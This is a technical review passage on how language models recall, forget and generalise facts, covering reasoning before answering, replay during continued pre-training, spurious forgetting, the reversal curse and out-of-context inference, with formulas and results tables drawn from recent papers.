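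In the proof, the model starts with hand-built weights that answer questions that contain explicit relation tokens. Fine-tuning does not change the value matrix that stores each subject's facts. The relation head first learns to map an answer to all the other answers of its type. Attention starts moving to the answers in the prompt only in the next step, the same order as in Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues' toy model. After these one or two gradient steps per matrix, the model can answer questions about subjects it never saw in fine-tuning.

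The theorem requires the fine-tuning data to contain every possible answer. If no fine-tuning example has Canada in it, fine-tuning doesn't teach the relation head that Canada is a country. In experiments with 32 and 64 fine-tuning subjects, accuracy on other subjects rose with the number of different answers in the data, which is consistent with the theorem.

How the model stored the facts also mattered. Two one-layer models, one pre-trained on 256 subjects and the other on 2,048, both recalled all their facts and learned the fine-tuning examples perfectly. But the model with 2,048 subjects did worse on subjects left out of fine-tuning, and its heads matched the roles in the construction less closely. In the two-layer model, however, pre-training on more subjects had improved performance on new prompts.

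### Reasoning before a simple answer

Writing something before answering can help a large language model even when the question names the relation and needs only one fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on and off. It used 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, nearly all of which ask for a single fact.

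They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions for which at least one answer was right. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both sets, and in some cases almost doubled it. With reasoning, the models therefore reached answers that they rarely or never gave directly. Simple questions benefited at least as much as those labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning, although there were few of the latter.

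Part of the gain didn't depend on what the models wrote. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the model must have made some use of the extra computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

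The rest of the improvement came from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement. In the Nepal example, the model named Birendra when given the facts, but named the seventh king when given filler text of the same length.

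The related facts can also be wrong. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when all the checked facts in the reasoning were correct, but 32.2% were right when at least one was false. The figures for SimpleQA-Verified were 41.4% and 26.4%. A hard question could cause both false facts and a wrong answer, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts were still less likely to give the right answer.

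Huang and colleagues cite this work, but their theorem explains only a small part of it. In their model, the written token supplies a relation missing from the prompt. The questions in this work already state the relation, and the helpful text is usually about neighbouring facts. In both cases, new text changes the input from which the model looks up the answer. The benefit of meaningless filler needs another explanation.

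*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many facts could benefit. It took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it given the article text before it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled.

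The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A model counted as having encoded a fact if it passed at least one of two tests, but as knowing the fact only if it passed all four questions. Two of those questions asked for the subject instead of the answer, and models did worse on these. They were no worse at recognising the right subject in a multiple-choice version, which supports Calderon and colleagues' view that the models had encoded the information.

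Further training can make some of these facts easier to recall without any written reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers and training makes correct ones more likely and wrong ones less likely. They removed every test question about a fact in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, compared with 29.5% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The average relative gain across three models and several question sets was about 27%. Prompting the original models to reason step by step gave smaller and inconsistent gains, though these models had no special reasoning mode, unlike those in *Thinking to Recall*.

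The training mostly raised the probability of correct answers that had been among the models' less likely guesses. With 256 samples per question, the original models could usually produce the same answers. On SimpleQA, where they were right only about 4% or 5% of the time, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement.

The most useful training questions were those that a model had failed in all 128 attempts beforehand. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone gave about 83% of the full gain. This looks like the opposite of the supervised experiments, where training on facts that a model never produced did the most damage. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen a right answer once the model has produced it, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies the answer whether or not the model has stored it. Yang and colleagues found that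 some of these rare right answers turned up during reinforcement learning and then became steadily more common.

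## Continued pre-training: why old facts fade and why replay helps

Developers can add to a model's knowledge by continuing its pre-training on new text, such as legal documents or recent news. The training loss is calculated in the same way, but the new text rarely repeats the old facts, so the model may lose them. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Haoyu Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) analyses this forgetting in a one-layer transformer. In its theory, penalising changes to the weights only slows the forgetting, while replay changes the solution that training converges to.

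### Support that follows frequencies

The model has linear attention and no MLP, and is similar to the one in which Nichani and colleagues calculated the order of learning. We write $z_s$ for the attention score of token $s$ and $y_{o,s}$ for its support for answer $o$. In this version, a name can have several tokens and a relation is a whole template, so different people can share a first name and different facts can share a phrase.

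Each training example that contains $s$ changes its support by

$$\Delta y_{o,s} = \eta_Y\, z_s\,(1_{o\text{ is right}} - p_o)$$

where $\eta_Y$ is the learning rate for support and $p_o$ is the answer's current probability. Suppose three quarters of the people called Ada come from Paris and the rest from Tokyo, and nothing else in the prompt helps. When the model gives Paris a probability of 0.75, an Ada from Paris raises the support for Paris by 0.25 (in units of $\eta_Y z_s$), and an Ada from Tokyo lowers it by 0.75. These changes cancel on average, because Adas from Paris are three times as common. The support keeps moving back and forth around the value that matches the frequencies in the text.

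For a prompt of $L$ tokens, Wang and colleagues give this value as

$$u_{o,s} = \frac{1}{z_s}\Big[\ln \Pr(s\mid o) + \frac{1}{L}\ln \Pr(o)\Big]$$

The tokens' contributions then add up to the answer's log probability under naive Bayes, which treats the tokens as independent given the answer. The theorem treats attention as fixed by assuming that it is learned much more slowly than support. The distance from the target shrinks with training, but the random order of the examples adds fluctuations that never disappear.

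The distance shrinks at a rate that depends on the matrix $H = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ contains the target probabilities. According to the paper, tokens with few likely answers converge quickly because the eigenvalues of $H$ are small, but small eigenvalues make convergence slower. With two answers, the nonzero eigenvalue is 0.5 when both are equally likely and 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%.

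The target also describes a token's associations better than it describes individual facts. Because the contributions are only added together, some sets of facts can't be stored with any weights, as with the two-list method. If an answer never occurs with a token, the support has no finite target, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

### Attention and the size of the answer vector

Attention also learns, and gradient flow ties it to support. Let $G_o$ be the difference between the right answer (1 or 0) and the predicted probability. For a prompt that contains $s$, the equations have the same form as in Nichani and colleagues' model:

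$$\dot y_{o,s} = \eta_Y z_s G_o, \qquad \dot z_s = \eta_Z \sum_o y_{o,s} G_o$$

Multiplying the left equation by $y_{o,s}/\eta_Y$ and summing over the answers gives $z_s\sum_o y_{o,s}G_o$. Multiplying the right one by $z_s/\eta_Z$ gives the same expression, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left[\frac{z_s^2}{\eta_Z} - \frac{\|y_s\|^2}{\eta_Y}\right] = 0$$

If a token's attention score and its answer vector $y_s$ both start near zero, the score stays proportional to the vector's length. The theorem as printed squares the two learning rates, which gives a quantity that is constant only if the rates are equal, but the theory assumes they are very different. The version above comes from the proof in the paper's appendix.

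Wang and colleagues insert the target into this law to get a "diversity index" for each token:

$$DI_s = C - c\,\Big(\sum_o\big[\ln \Pr(s\mid o) + \tfrac{1}{L}\ln\Pr(o)\big]^2\Big)^{1/4}$$

The published formula gives $c$ as the square root of $\eta_Z/\eta_Y$. Under the corrected law, $c$ is the fourth root, but the ranking of the tokens is the same. A high index goes with low attention.

The paper says that a word like "the", which occurs with many answers, has a high index because $\ln\Pr(s\mid o)$ is negative and large in size. In the formula, large logarithms lower the index. The next table compares three tokens when Paris and Tokyo are equally likely answers, leaving out the small $\ln\Pr(o)$ term:

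| Token | Share of Paris prompts containing it | Share of Tokyo prompts containing it | Sum of squared logarithms | Same sum after subtracting the token's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| A rare filler word | 1% | 1% | 42.4 | 0 |
| An informative word | 50% | 1% | 21.7 | 7.7 |

The printed formula would give the filler word more attention than the informative one. This doesn't happen under gradient flow, because the values of $G_o$ sum to zero over the answers, so a token's average support never changes. If that average starts near zero, only the differences between answers can grow, as in the last column. With this correction, the formula is consistent with the paper's conclusion that tokens get more attention when they narrow down the answer.

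In one-layer models trained with linear or softmax attention, the correlation between attention and the index was below −0.8. This supports the link in the kind of model the theory was derived for.

### Five biographies or one

The larger test used Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, both trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each of the five attributes had 100 templates, some quite indirect. For example, "creates so many passwords but they all contain 'ZQSG'" leads up to a birthplace. The models then had to complete three further biographies of each person.

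| Model | Biographies per person | First token right, training wordings | First token right, new wordings | Whole answer right, new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 95.44% | 94.65% | 81.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 95.82% | 15.42% | 2.71% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 | 95.75% | 95.08% | 83.43% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 96.15% | 13.80% | 2.94% |

Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar benefit from rewording when they tested extraction with questions. Wang and colleagues explain the benefit through attention. When there are more biographies per person, each template occurs with more people, and so with a more even mix of answers. The template's tokens are then less useful for predicting the answer and receive less attention, leaving more for the person's name. For one example person, the models trained on several biographies attended more to the name.

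This may be only part of the explanation. Even when each person has a single biography, 100,000 people and 100 templates mean that each template occurs with about 1,000 people, so its answers should be fairly well mixed. A deep model can also store an answer under the combination of a name and one wording, which the one-layer model can't do because its tokens contribute separately.

### What new text overwrites

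When pre-training continues on new text alone, the model moves toward the frequencies in that text, and the old values affect only where training starts. In Wang and colleagues' equations, a token's support changes only when the token appears in the text, so a surname missing from the new text keeps all its old associations. This contradicts their conclusion that the model will forget the old knowledge completely.

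Suppose that 80% of the Adas in the old text come from Paris and 20% from Lima, while in the new text it's 10% and 90%. Ada Novak, who is in the old text, comes from Paris. The surname "Novak" gives Paris a lead of 2 over Lima and doesn't appear in the new text. We can treat the first name's lead as settling at the logarithm of the ratio between the two cities:

| Training text | Lead from "Ada" | Lead from "Novak" | Probability of Paris |
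|---|---|---|---|
| Old only | 1.39 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Then new only | −2.20 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Then 90% new and 10% old | −1.59 | 2 | 0.60 |

After training on the new text alone, the model answers "Lima", although half of what it knew about Ada Novak is intact. With 10% replay, 17% of the target for "Ada" comes from Paris. That is enough to keep the right answer ahead, even if the replayed text doesn't mention Ada Novak herself.

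A common alternative to replay adds a penalty for changing the weights:

$$\frac{k}{2}\sum_i \omega_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the importance of weight $\theta_i$. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the version used in the experiments, estimates importance from how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. Suppose "Ada" has an attention score of 1 and originally supports Paris by 0.69 and Lima by −0.69. If only the support for Paris is protected, training can still raise the support for Lima to 2.89. Paris's lead over Lima then falls to −2.20, the same as without the penalty, and the penalty stays at zero because the protected weight hasn't changed.

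If both are protected, the end point does move. With $k\omega = 0.1$ for each, the lead settles at −1.21. The claim that regularisation never changes the end point therefore holds only if some importance weights are close to zero. Wang and colleagues expect this in practice because a model has many more parameters than its facts require.

In one experiment, the models continued training on biographies of 20,000 new people. Without a penalty, Pythia's first-token accuracy on the original people fell to 9.1%. An elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalty slowed the early decline, but accuracy still ended between 8.7% and 9.1% at the three strengths tested. The penalty made the new facts harder to learn. Exact-match accuracy on them was 68.5% without it and between 9.7% and 39.5% with it. But these runs stopped once the model could give the first tokens of the new answers, so they don't show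 where longer training would have ended.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that the same contrast between new data alone and replay holds for a different kind of model, one that already contains exact copies of an old and a new distribution and only has to learn how often to use each. If the two don't overlap and the old one has a share $\beta$, the loss on new data is $-\log(1-\beta)$. This is smallest at $\beta = 0$, so ordinary training on new data alone drives the old distribution's share to zero, even though keeping it would take no extra capacity. When a fraction $\lambda$ of the data is old, the best share is exactly $\lambda$. The result is about how often the model produces old material. It doesn't mean that 10% replay preserves 10% of the facts, because the model can use a name in the prompt to select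 which facts to use.

### How much old text is needed

Wang and colleagues tested replay with real biographies from pre-training and with text generated by the pre-trained model. LAMOL, an existing method, starts the generation from a special token. Their own method, called STOC, uses pieces of the new text:

1. The pre-trained model reads a new training example, and its attention to each token is averaged over all layers and heads.
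2. A sliding window picks out a short snippet with high attention.
3. The pre-trained model continues the snippet, and the result becomes replay text after near-duplicates have been removed.

High attention should pick out tokens with strong associations, such as "Ada". The text that the old model writes after them can then restore the old associations just where the new text changes them. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B with 10% replay:

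| Replay text | First token right, original people | Whole answer right, original people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 5.1% |
| Generated with LAMOL | 62.6% | 40.5% |
| Generated with STOC | 64.7% | 44.8% |
| Two real biographies each for half the people | 82.8% | 59.7% |
| One real biography each for everyone | 94.2% | 78.1% |

All five models got the first token right for about 95% of the new answers. Replay data that covered everyone once worked much better than data that covered half the people twice, but the people left out still benefited. If the model did as well on the people in the replay data as it did in the last row, it must have got the first token right for about 71% of the answers about the others, compared with 25% without replay. This may be because text about some Adas helps the model remember others, as in the example of Ada Novak.

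STOC's advantage over LAMOL was small in Qwen and much larger in Pythia. When half the training text was replay, Pythia gave the first token correctly for 55.9% of the original facts with STOC, 21.0% with LAMOL and 19.0% with randomly chosen snippets. Freezing the first six layers raised STOC's result to 59.1%. On three sets of real facts, Pythia retained 1 to 11 percentage points more old knowledge with STOC than with no replay.

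They also continued the training of two larger models on a billion tokens of legal text. Without replay, the larger model scored 23.6% on the non-legal questions of MMLU and 24.0% on the legal ones, where guessing gives 25%. It probably learned some law from this training, so it may have lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. With STOC, it scored 42.5% on the non-legal questions and 32.0% on the legal ones.

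Generated replay has worked better when the goal was to preserve general abilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) let models generate text without a prompt and penalised changes in their predictions on that text. This almost eliminated forgetting when a 205-million-parameter model learned from mathematical text and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned a hardware description language. The generated text worked as well as real or substitute pre-training data. Unlike EWC's penalty, this one applies to the model's outputs, so the weights can change freely as long as the predictions stay the same.

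Those tests measured loss on general text and performance on standard benchmarks, and a modest sample of text can represent the material they cover. Preserving separate facts about 100,000 people is harder, because the sample has to contain those facts, or at least tokens related to them. Marek and colleagues also found that replay can't overcome a lack of capacity. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had so little spare capacity that it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

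For general text, very little replay can be enough to prevent forgetting. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, report that a mixture with 1% pre-training data kept models from forgetting the pre-training set. *Replay on Demand* (2026) looks for replay examples on which the model's loss has risen above the original model's, and focuses replay on what the model is forgetting. Such a method can't detect that a fact has been forgotten if the fact isn't represented in its replay data.

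Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) prove in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* that a small network can forget an earlier task even if all the old examples stay in the training data. The network learns a series of classification tasks, where each example contains a useful signal and random noise. Forgetting can happen when the noise it memorises from later tasks outweighs the earlier task's signal. But the theorem concerns accuracy on new examples of the old task. Recalling a replayed fact is easier, because the model has already seen the answer.

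### Facts that remain out of reach

Low accuracy on old facts doesn't show that the model has erased them. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pre-trained a model on biographies of 100,000 people and fine-tuned it on questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. (Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar collapse after fine-tuning on new people.)

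To test whether the model still stored the original facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained copies of it on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. A copy that no longer stored the facts in the second half would have failed. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies taken during the first 150 steps and 96% for copies from the end of the run. The collapse therefore happened almost entirely because the model lost access to facts it still stored, which they call spurious forgetting.

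The paper attributes the drop in accuracy on the old questions to lost "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. The first 150 steps of the new training changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question training had, and seemed to undo it. Later steps changed the lower layers in very different directions. Freezing some of the lower layers, including the embeddings, raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to as much as 44%. The best EWC run reached 13%, LAMOL reached 19%, and replaying a fifth of the old questions reached 77%. Fewer than 20% of LAMOL's generated texts passed checks for format, duplication and agreement with real data.

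Wang and colleagues did not run such a recovery test, so the model may still have stored some of the facts that scored low in their experiment. Their theory allows for this. In the example above, "Novak" still supports Paris after the model has started to answer "Lima", and correcting the first name's associations would restore the right answer.

The same thing can happen when a model learns one fact at a time. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in succession. At the end, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts if each fact had been taught by repeating one statement, and 46% if the training examples were varied. In a follow-up experiment, using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of an earlier fact by 37.6 percentage points, while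 using them for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect. Even when the model failed every question about facts taught by repetition, it kept a median of 69% of the increase in log probability that training had given to a statement of the fact.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on new facts can suppress recall of old ones and later partly restore it. They pre-trained a transformer on two groups of people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered without replay, and then slowly declined.

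In their simplified model, the input vectors of all facts share a common part of strength $\alpha$. If $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient on the new facts, the internal vector $h$ of every old fact moves according to

$$\dot h \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

This common shift favours the answers on B's list, so the model picks them over A's answers even though the differences between A's facts are still there. The network also rescales each vector to a fixed length, so a large shift shrinks the part specific to each fact. This shrinking helps while the specific parts still point to wrong answers for the new people. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift hinders it, so training reverses the shift and many of A's facts become accessible again. Smaller changes that differ from fact to fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

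Subtracting the average change in the answer scores removed the collapse in the transformer but not the slow decline. Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned the pre-trained OLMo 2 1B. Removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Without this removal, old facts recovered only when the new ones were arbitrary. When the model learned the manufacturers of real products, the old facts stayed hidden, probably because a product's name hints at the kind of company that makes it, so the common shift remained useful.

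When the new answers came from both lists, this mechanism produced only a gradual decline. Zheng and colleagues apparently gave the new people in their experiment the same range of possible answers as the old ones, so the sudden collapse they saw probably has another cause, such as the loss of task alignment they propose.

Replaying a small amount of old data may preserve stored information without keeping it accessible to the model's outputs. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) compared the outputs of continually trained classifiers with linear probes on their internal features. A small store of old examples was enough to keep the classes separable in those features, but correct outputs required a much larger one. The gap between the probes and the outputs disappeared only when nearly all the old data were replayed.

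## When a newly learned fact supports further conclusions

Fine-tuned models often recall a new fact perfectly but fail to draw further conclusions it supports. For example, a model that has learned that Ben's wife is Dora may be unable to name Dora's husband, and one that has learned that Ada lives in Paris may not predict that she probably speaks French. Whether a model draws such conclusions depends on the direction in which the text stated the fact, how training adjusts the weights, and what the model had learned earlier.

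### A fact stored in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". For example, a model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" can fail to answer "Who was the first woman in space?" GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real celebrities. It answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

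Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, explain the failure with a model that reads one token and predicts the next. A matrix Θ has a row for each token the model can read and a column for each token that can follow. Suppose the only tokens are "Ben" and "Dora", all four entries start at zero, and the model trains on "Ben Dora" with a learning rate of 1. It first gives each token a probability of one half, so a single step produces

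$$\Theta = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the top row, for Ben, "Dora" is now the likelier continuation. The bottom row, for Dora, has not changed, because the model never received "Dora" as an input. However long this training continues, it will not improve the model's predictions of what follows "Dora".

This is the same update rule as in the hand-worked memory, so the reverse score changes only to the extent that the two names' vectors overlap.

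The theorem covers a harder case, in which the training data contain many other pairs in both orders and a single pair in one order only. For any small positive ε, if the embeddings have enough dimensions, then with high probability

$$\frac{L_{\text{reverse}}(t)}{L_{\text{reverse}}(0)} \ge \left(\frac{L_{\text{train}}(t)}{L_{\text{train}}(0)}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.01, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value lowers the loss on the reversed pair by at most 7%. The other pairs don't help because they have almost no weights in common with the test pair. Zhu, Huang and colleagues find the same asymmetry in a one-layer transformer. A loss function that treated both orders alike would remove it, but after reading "John is tall" the model would also learn to write "tall is John". (As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal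 Curse* (2026) points out, a fair test needs a valid inverse relation, such as husband for wife, and not just the same words in the opposite order.)

Deeper models have weights that many facts share, so they can learn that two relations are inverses. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on invented people and their relatives. A model trained on 10,000 groups of people, with ten descriptions of each group, correctly completed 95% of prompts like "A is the father of B. B is the son of" for people it had never seen, compared with 13.5% when trained on one description of each group.

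Learning the rule did not make stored facts reversible. Under suitable training conditions, models trained on a fact only in the form "A is the father of B" could answer "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time. That question uses the inverse relation but keeps A before B, as in the training text. Accuracy fell substantially when the question started from B. Zhu, Liu and colleagues conclude that word order causes most of the failure, which agrees with the one-layer account.

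Training a model to predict earlier words from later ones helps it answer reversed questions. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little evidence that such a model stores a single fact it can use in both directions. Their probes suggest that it stores each direction separately.

The gap is much smaller in current models. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. They also found that reasoning before answering narrowed the gap across the models they tested. These models have probably read many of the facts in both orders, so the scores don't measure how well they reverse a fact they have seen in only one order.

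The models' success at reversed multiple-choice questions, described earlier, doesn't prove that they store the association in both directions. If "Ben" is among the options for Dora's husband, the model can look up Ben's wife and find Dora, which requires only the forward fact.

### Two matrices or their product

Models draw other conclusions much more easily. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study out-of-context reasoning, where a model combines separate pieces of its training data to reach a conclusion that appears in none of them. They teach a model where everyone in a group lives and which language some of them speak, then ask it which language the others speak.

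Whether a one-layer model can do this depends on whether two of its matrices are trained separately or merged into one. The value matrix of the earlier sections is really the product of these two, which Huang, Zhu and colleagues call the value and output matrices. Theorists usually merge them for simplicity. Merging them doesn't change what the model can represent, provided the inner dimension is large enough, but it changes which solution training finds.

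Four entries are enough to show why. Ada and Ben both live in Paris, and the training data say that Ada speaks French but don't mention Ben's language. Each entry is the lead that a person's name gives an answer over its rivals:

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The training data fix three entries and leave x open. Once the model gets every training example right, training can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by making the weights larger. Gradient descent then gradually turns the weights towards the solution that achieves the required leads with the smallest weights. How we measure "smallest" depends on which weights we train.

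If we train the merged matrix, the measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here it is $\sqrt{3+x^2}$, which is smallest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Ben's language.

If we train the two factors, the measure is the sum of the squared entries of both factors. For a given product, the smallest possible value of that sum is twice the product's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. For our matrix, the nuclear norm is

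$$\sqrt{3+x^2+2|x-1|}$$

This equals 2.24 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1. The model therefore predicts French from Ben as strongly as from Ada.

The factors also offer a more intuitive explanation. One contains a hidden vector for each person and the other contains one for each answer, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors. Training on Ada pulls the vectors for "Paris" and "French" towards hers, so they become similar to each other. Training on Ben then pulls his vector towards the one for "Paris", which also brings it closer to "French". In the merged matrix, the entry for Ben and French is a separate number, and no training example raises it above his entries for other languages.

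With more people in Paris, let $m_{\text{train}}$ be the number whose language the model learns and $m_{\text{test}}$ the number whose language it has to infer. The same calculation then gives

$$x = \min\left(\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\ 1\right)$$

Huang, Zhu and colleagues prove that this is also a lower bound on the right answer's lead in their full one-layer model. If one of four Parisians is a known French speaker, the right answer for the other three has a lead of 0.58. Their experiment used 80 subjects, 20 pairs of facts and implications, and the same one-in-four ratio. Both versions of the model fitted the training data perfectly. The version with two factors also got all the missing implications right, while the merged version failed on them.

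The proof assumes that attention is fixed and equal on subject and relation. It also has a gap, because the bound describes the best solution to the minimisation problem, while gradient descent on two factors is guaranteed to approach only a stationary point. The negative result is firmer, since a merged model that starts with equal weights never does better than guessing among the possible implications, even when attention is trainable.

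Several of the one-layer theories described earlier, including that of Nichani and colleagues, use a merged matrix. These theories can explain how a model stores the facts it trains on, but they may fail to predict conclusions that a real transformer would draw from those facts.

### The same inference from an accidental link

The calculation does not depend on why Parisians speak French, so it also links facts that are unrelated. If the training data state that Ada lives in Paris and programs in Java, the model will predict that Ben, who also lives in Paris, programs in Java. Huang, Zhu and colleagues argue that this explains both the useful generalisation and some of the false statements that follow fine-tuning.

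They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on invented people, with five pairs of linked answers for each kind of link. A fifth of the people had both answers in the training data. For the rest, the researchers measured how high the model ranked the linked answer, with 0 for first place:

| Link | Average rank, best model | Average rank, worst model |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
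| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

A model that picked at random among the five answers of the right kind would average 2. By that standard, every model learned the real link, while the accidental links strongly affected some models and had little or no effect on others. The wrong languages also conflict with what a model had already learned about the city.

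"Hallucination" is a little harsh for these errors, since every accidental link held without exception in the training data. The errors also differ from the forgetting that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because here the model draws a conclusion about someone whose answer it was never given.

### Making a fact reversible without reversing it

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that a one-layer model with separate matrices still can't reverse facts if it trains only on forward ones. Training on "Ben's wife is Dora" fixes one entry of the matrices' product, and the solution with the smallest nuclear norm leaves the others at zero, including the entry for the reversed fact.

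They then add sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". For Ben and Dora, these fix two more entries:

| | Reading "Ben" | Reading "Dora" |
|---|---|---|
| Support for "Ben" | 1 | x |
| Support for "Dora" | 1 | 1 |

The nuclear norm is the same function of x as before, so it is again smallest at x = 1, and "Dora" now supports "Ben" as strongly as it supports "Dora". The answer therefore depends on the relation. In the proof, the vector for "husband" is the exact opposite of the vector for "wife". Training on wives has made "wife" support the wives' names, so "husband" counts against those names, including "Dora", and the model answers "Ben". A real model may not represent the two relations as exact opposites.

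In a test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 100 invented couples, training on forward facts alone left accuracy on reversed questions near zero. The plain identity sentences didn't help, because the model tended to copy the name in the question. Accuracy rose to about 50% when Ma and colleagues rephrased them as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. This wording never puts the two names in reverse order, but it spells out that the relations are inverses, so it carries more information than the theory suggests. Accuracy also depended heavily on name length, falling from nearly 100% when each "name" was a one-token number to about 10% for three-token names.

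### What earlier training has to provide

In the one-layer theory, the model learns the facts and the link between them in the same training run. But developers who fine-tune a model usually supply only the new fact and rely on pre-training for the related facts and the link. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned OLMo-7B on sentences like "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and tested whether it would complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese".

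They divide the work among three groups of components, where a component is an attention head or MLP at a particular layer and token:

- Informative components store the new fact. Copying the fine-tuned weights of one such component into the original model makes the right conclusion more likely.
- Upstream components process the prompt and pass the informative ones a suitable input, here a vector for John Doe. Their output matters more once later layers have their fine-tuned weights.
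- Downstream components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Their own weights don't have to change, but they help only when they receive the new information.

For this question, the informative components were mostly MLPs in the early and middle layers at the person's name. Another kind of question requires the model to use the new fact in the second step of its reasoning. For example, after learning that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, the model is asked to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple, so it must first identify the city as Tokyo. For this kind of question, the informative components were in late layers at the end of the prompt.

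To test this division, Feng and colleagues froze some layers during fine-tuning and measured the average rank of the right answer, again counting from 0:

| Frozen layers | New fact itself | Conclusion with new fact first | Conclusion with new fact second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | about 9 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

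The model recalled the new facts perfectly wherever it was allowed to store them, so a recall test would not have shown that their location determined which conclusions it could draw. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also finds two routes to fine-tuned facts, one at the name and one at the last token. Either route is sometimes enough on its own, but in other cases the model needs both.

Feng and colleagues propose that the downstream components form when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. If it has learned that someone lives in Tokyo and is then trained on a sentence stating that this person speaks Japanese, it can reduce its loss by learning to get from the stored city to the language. If it is trained on that sentence before learning the city, it has no stored city to start from and can only memorise the sentence.

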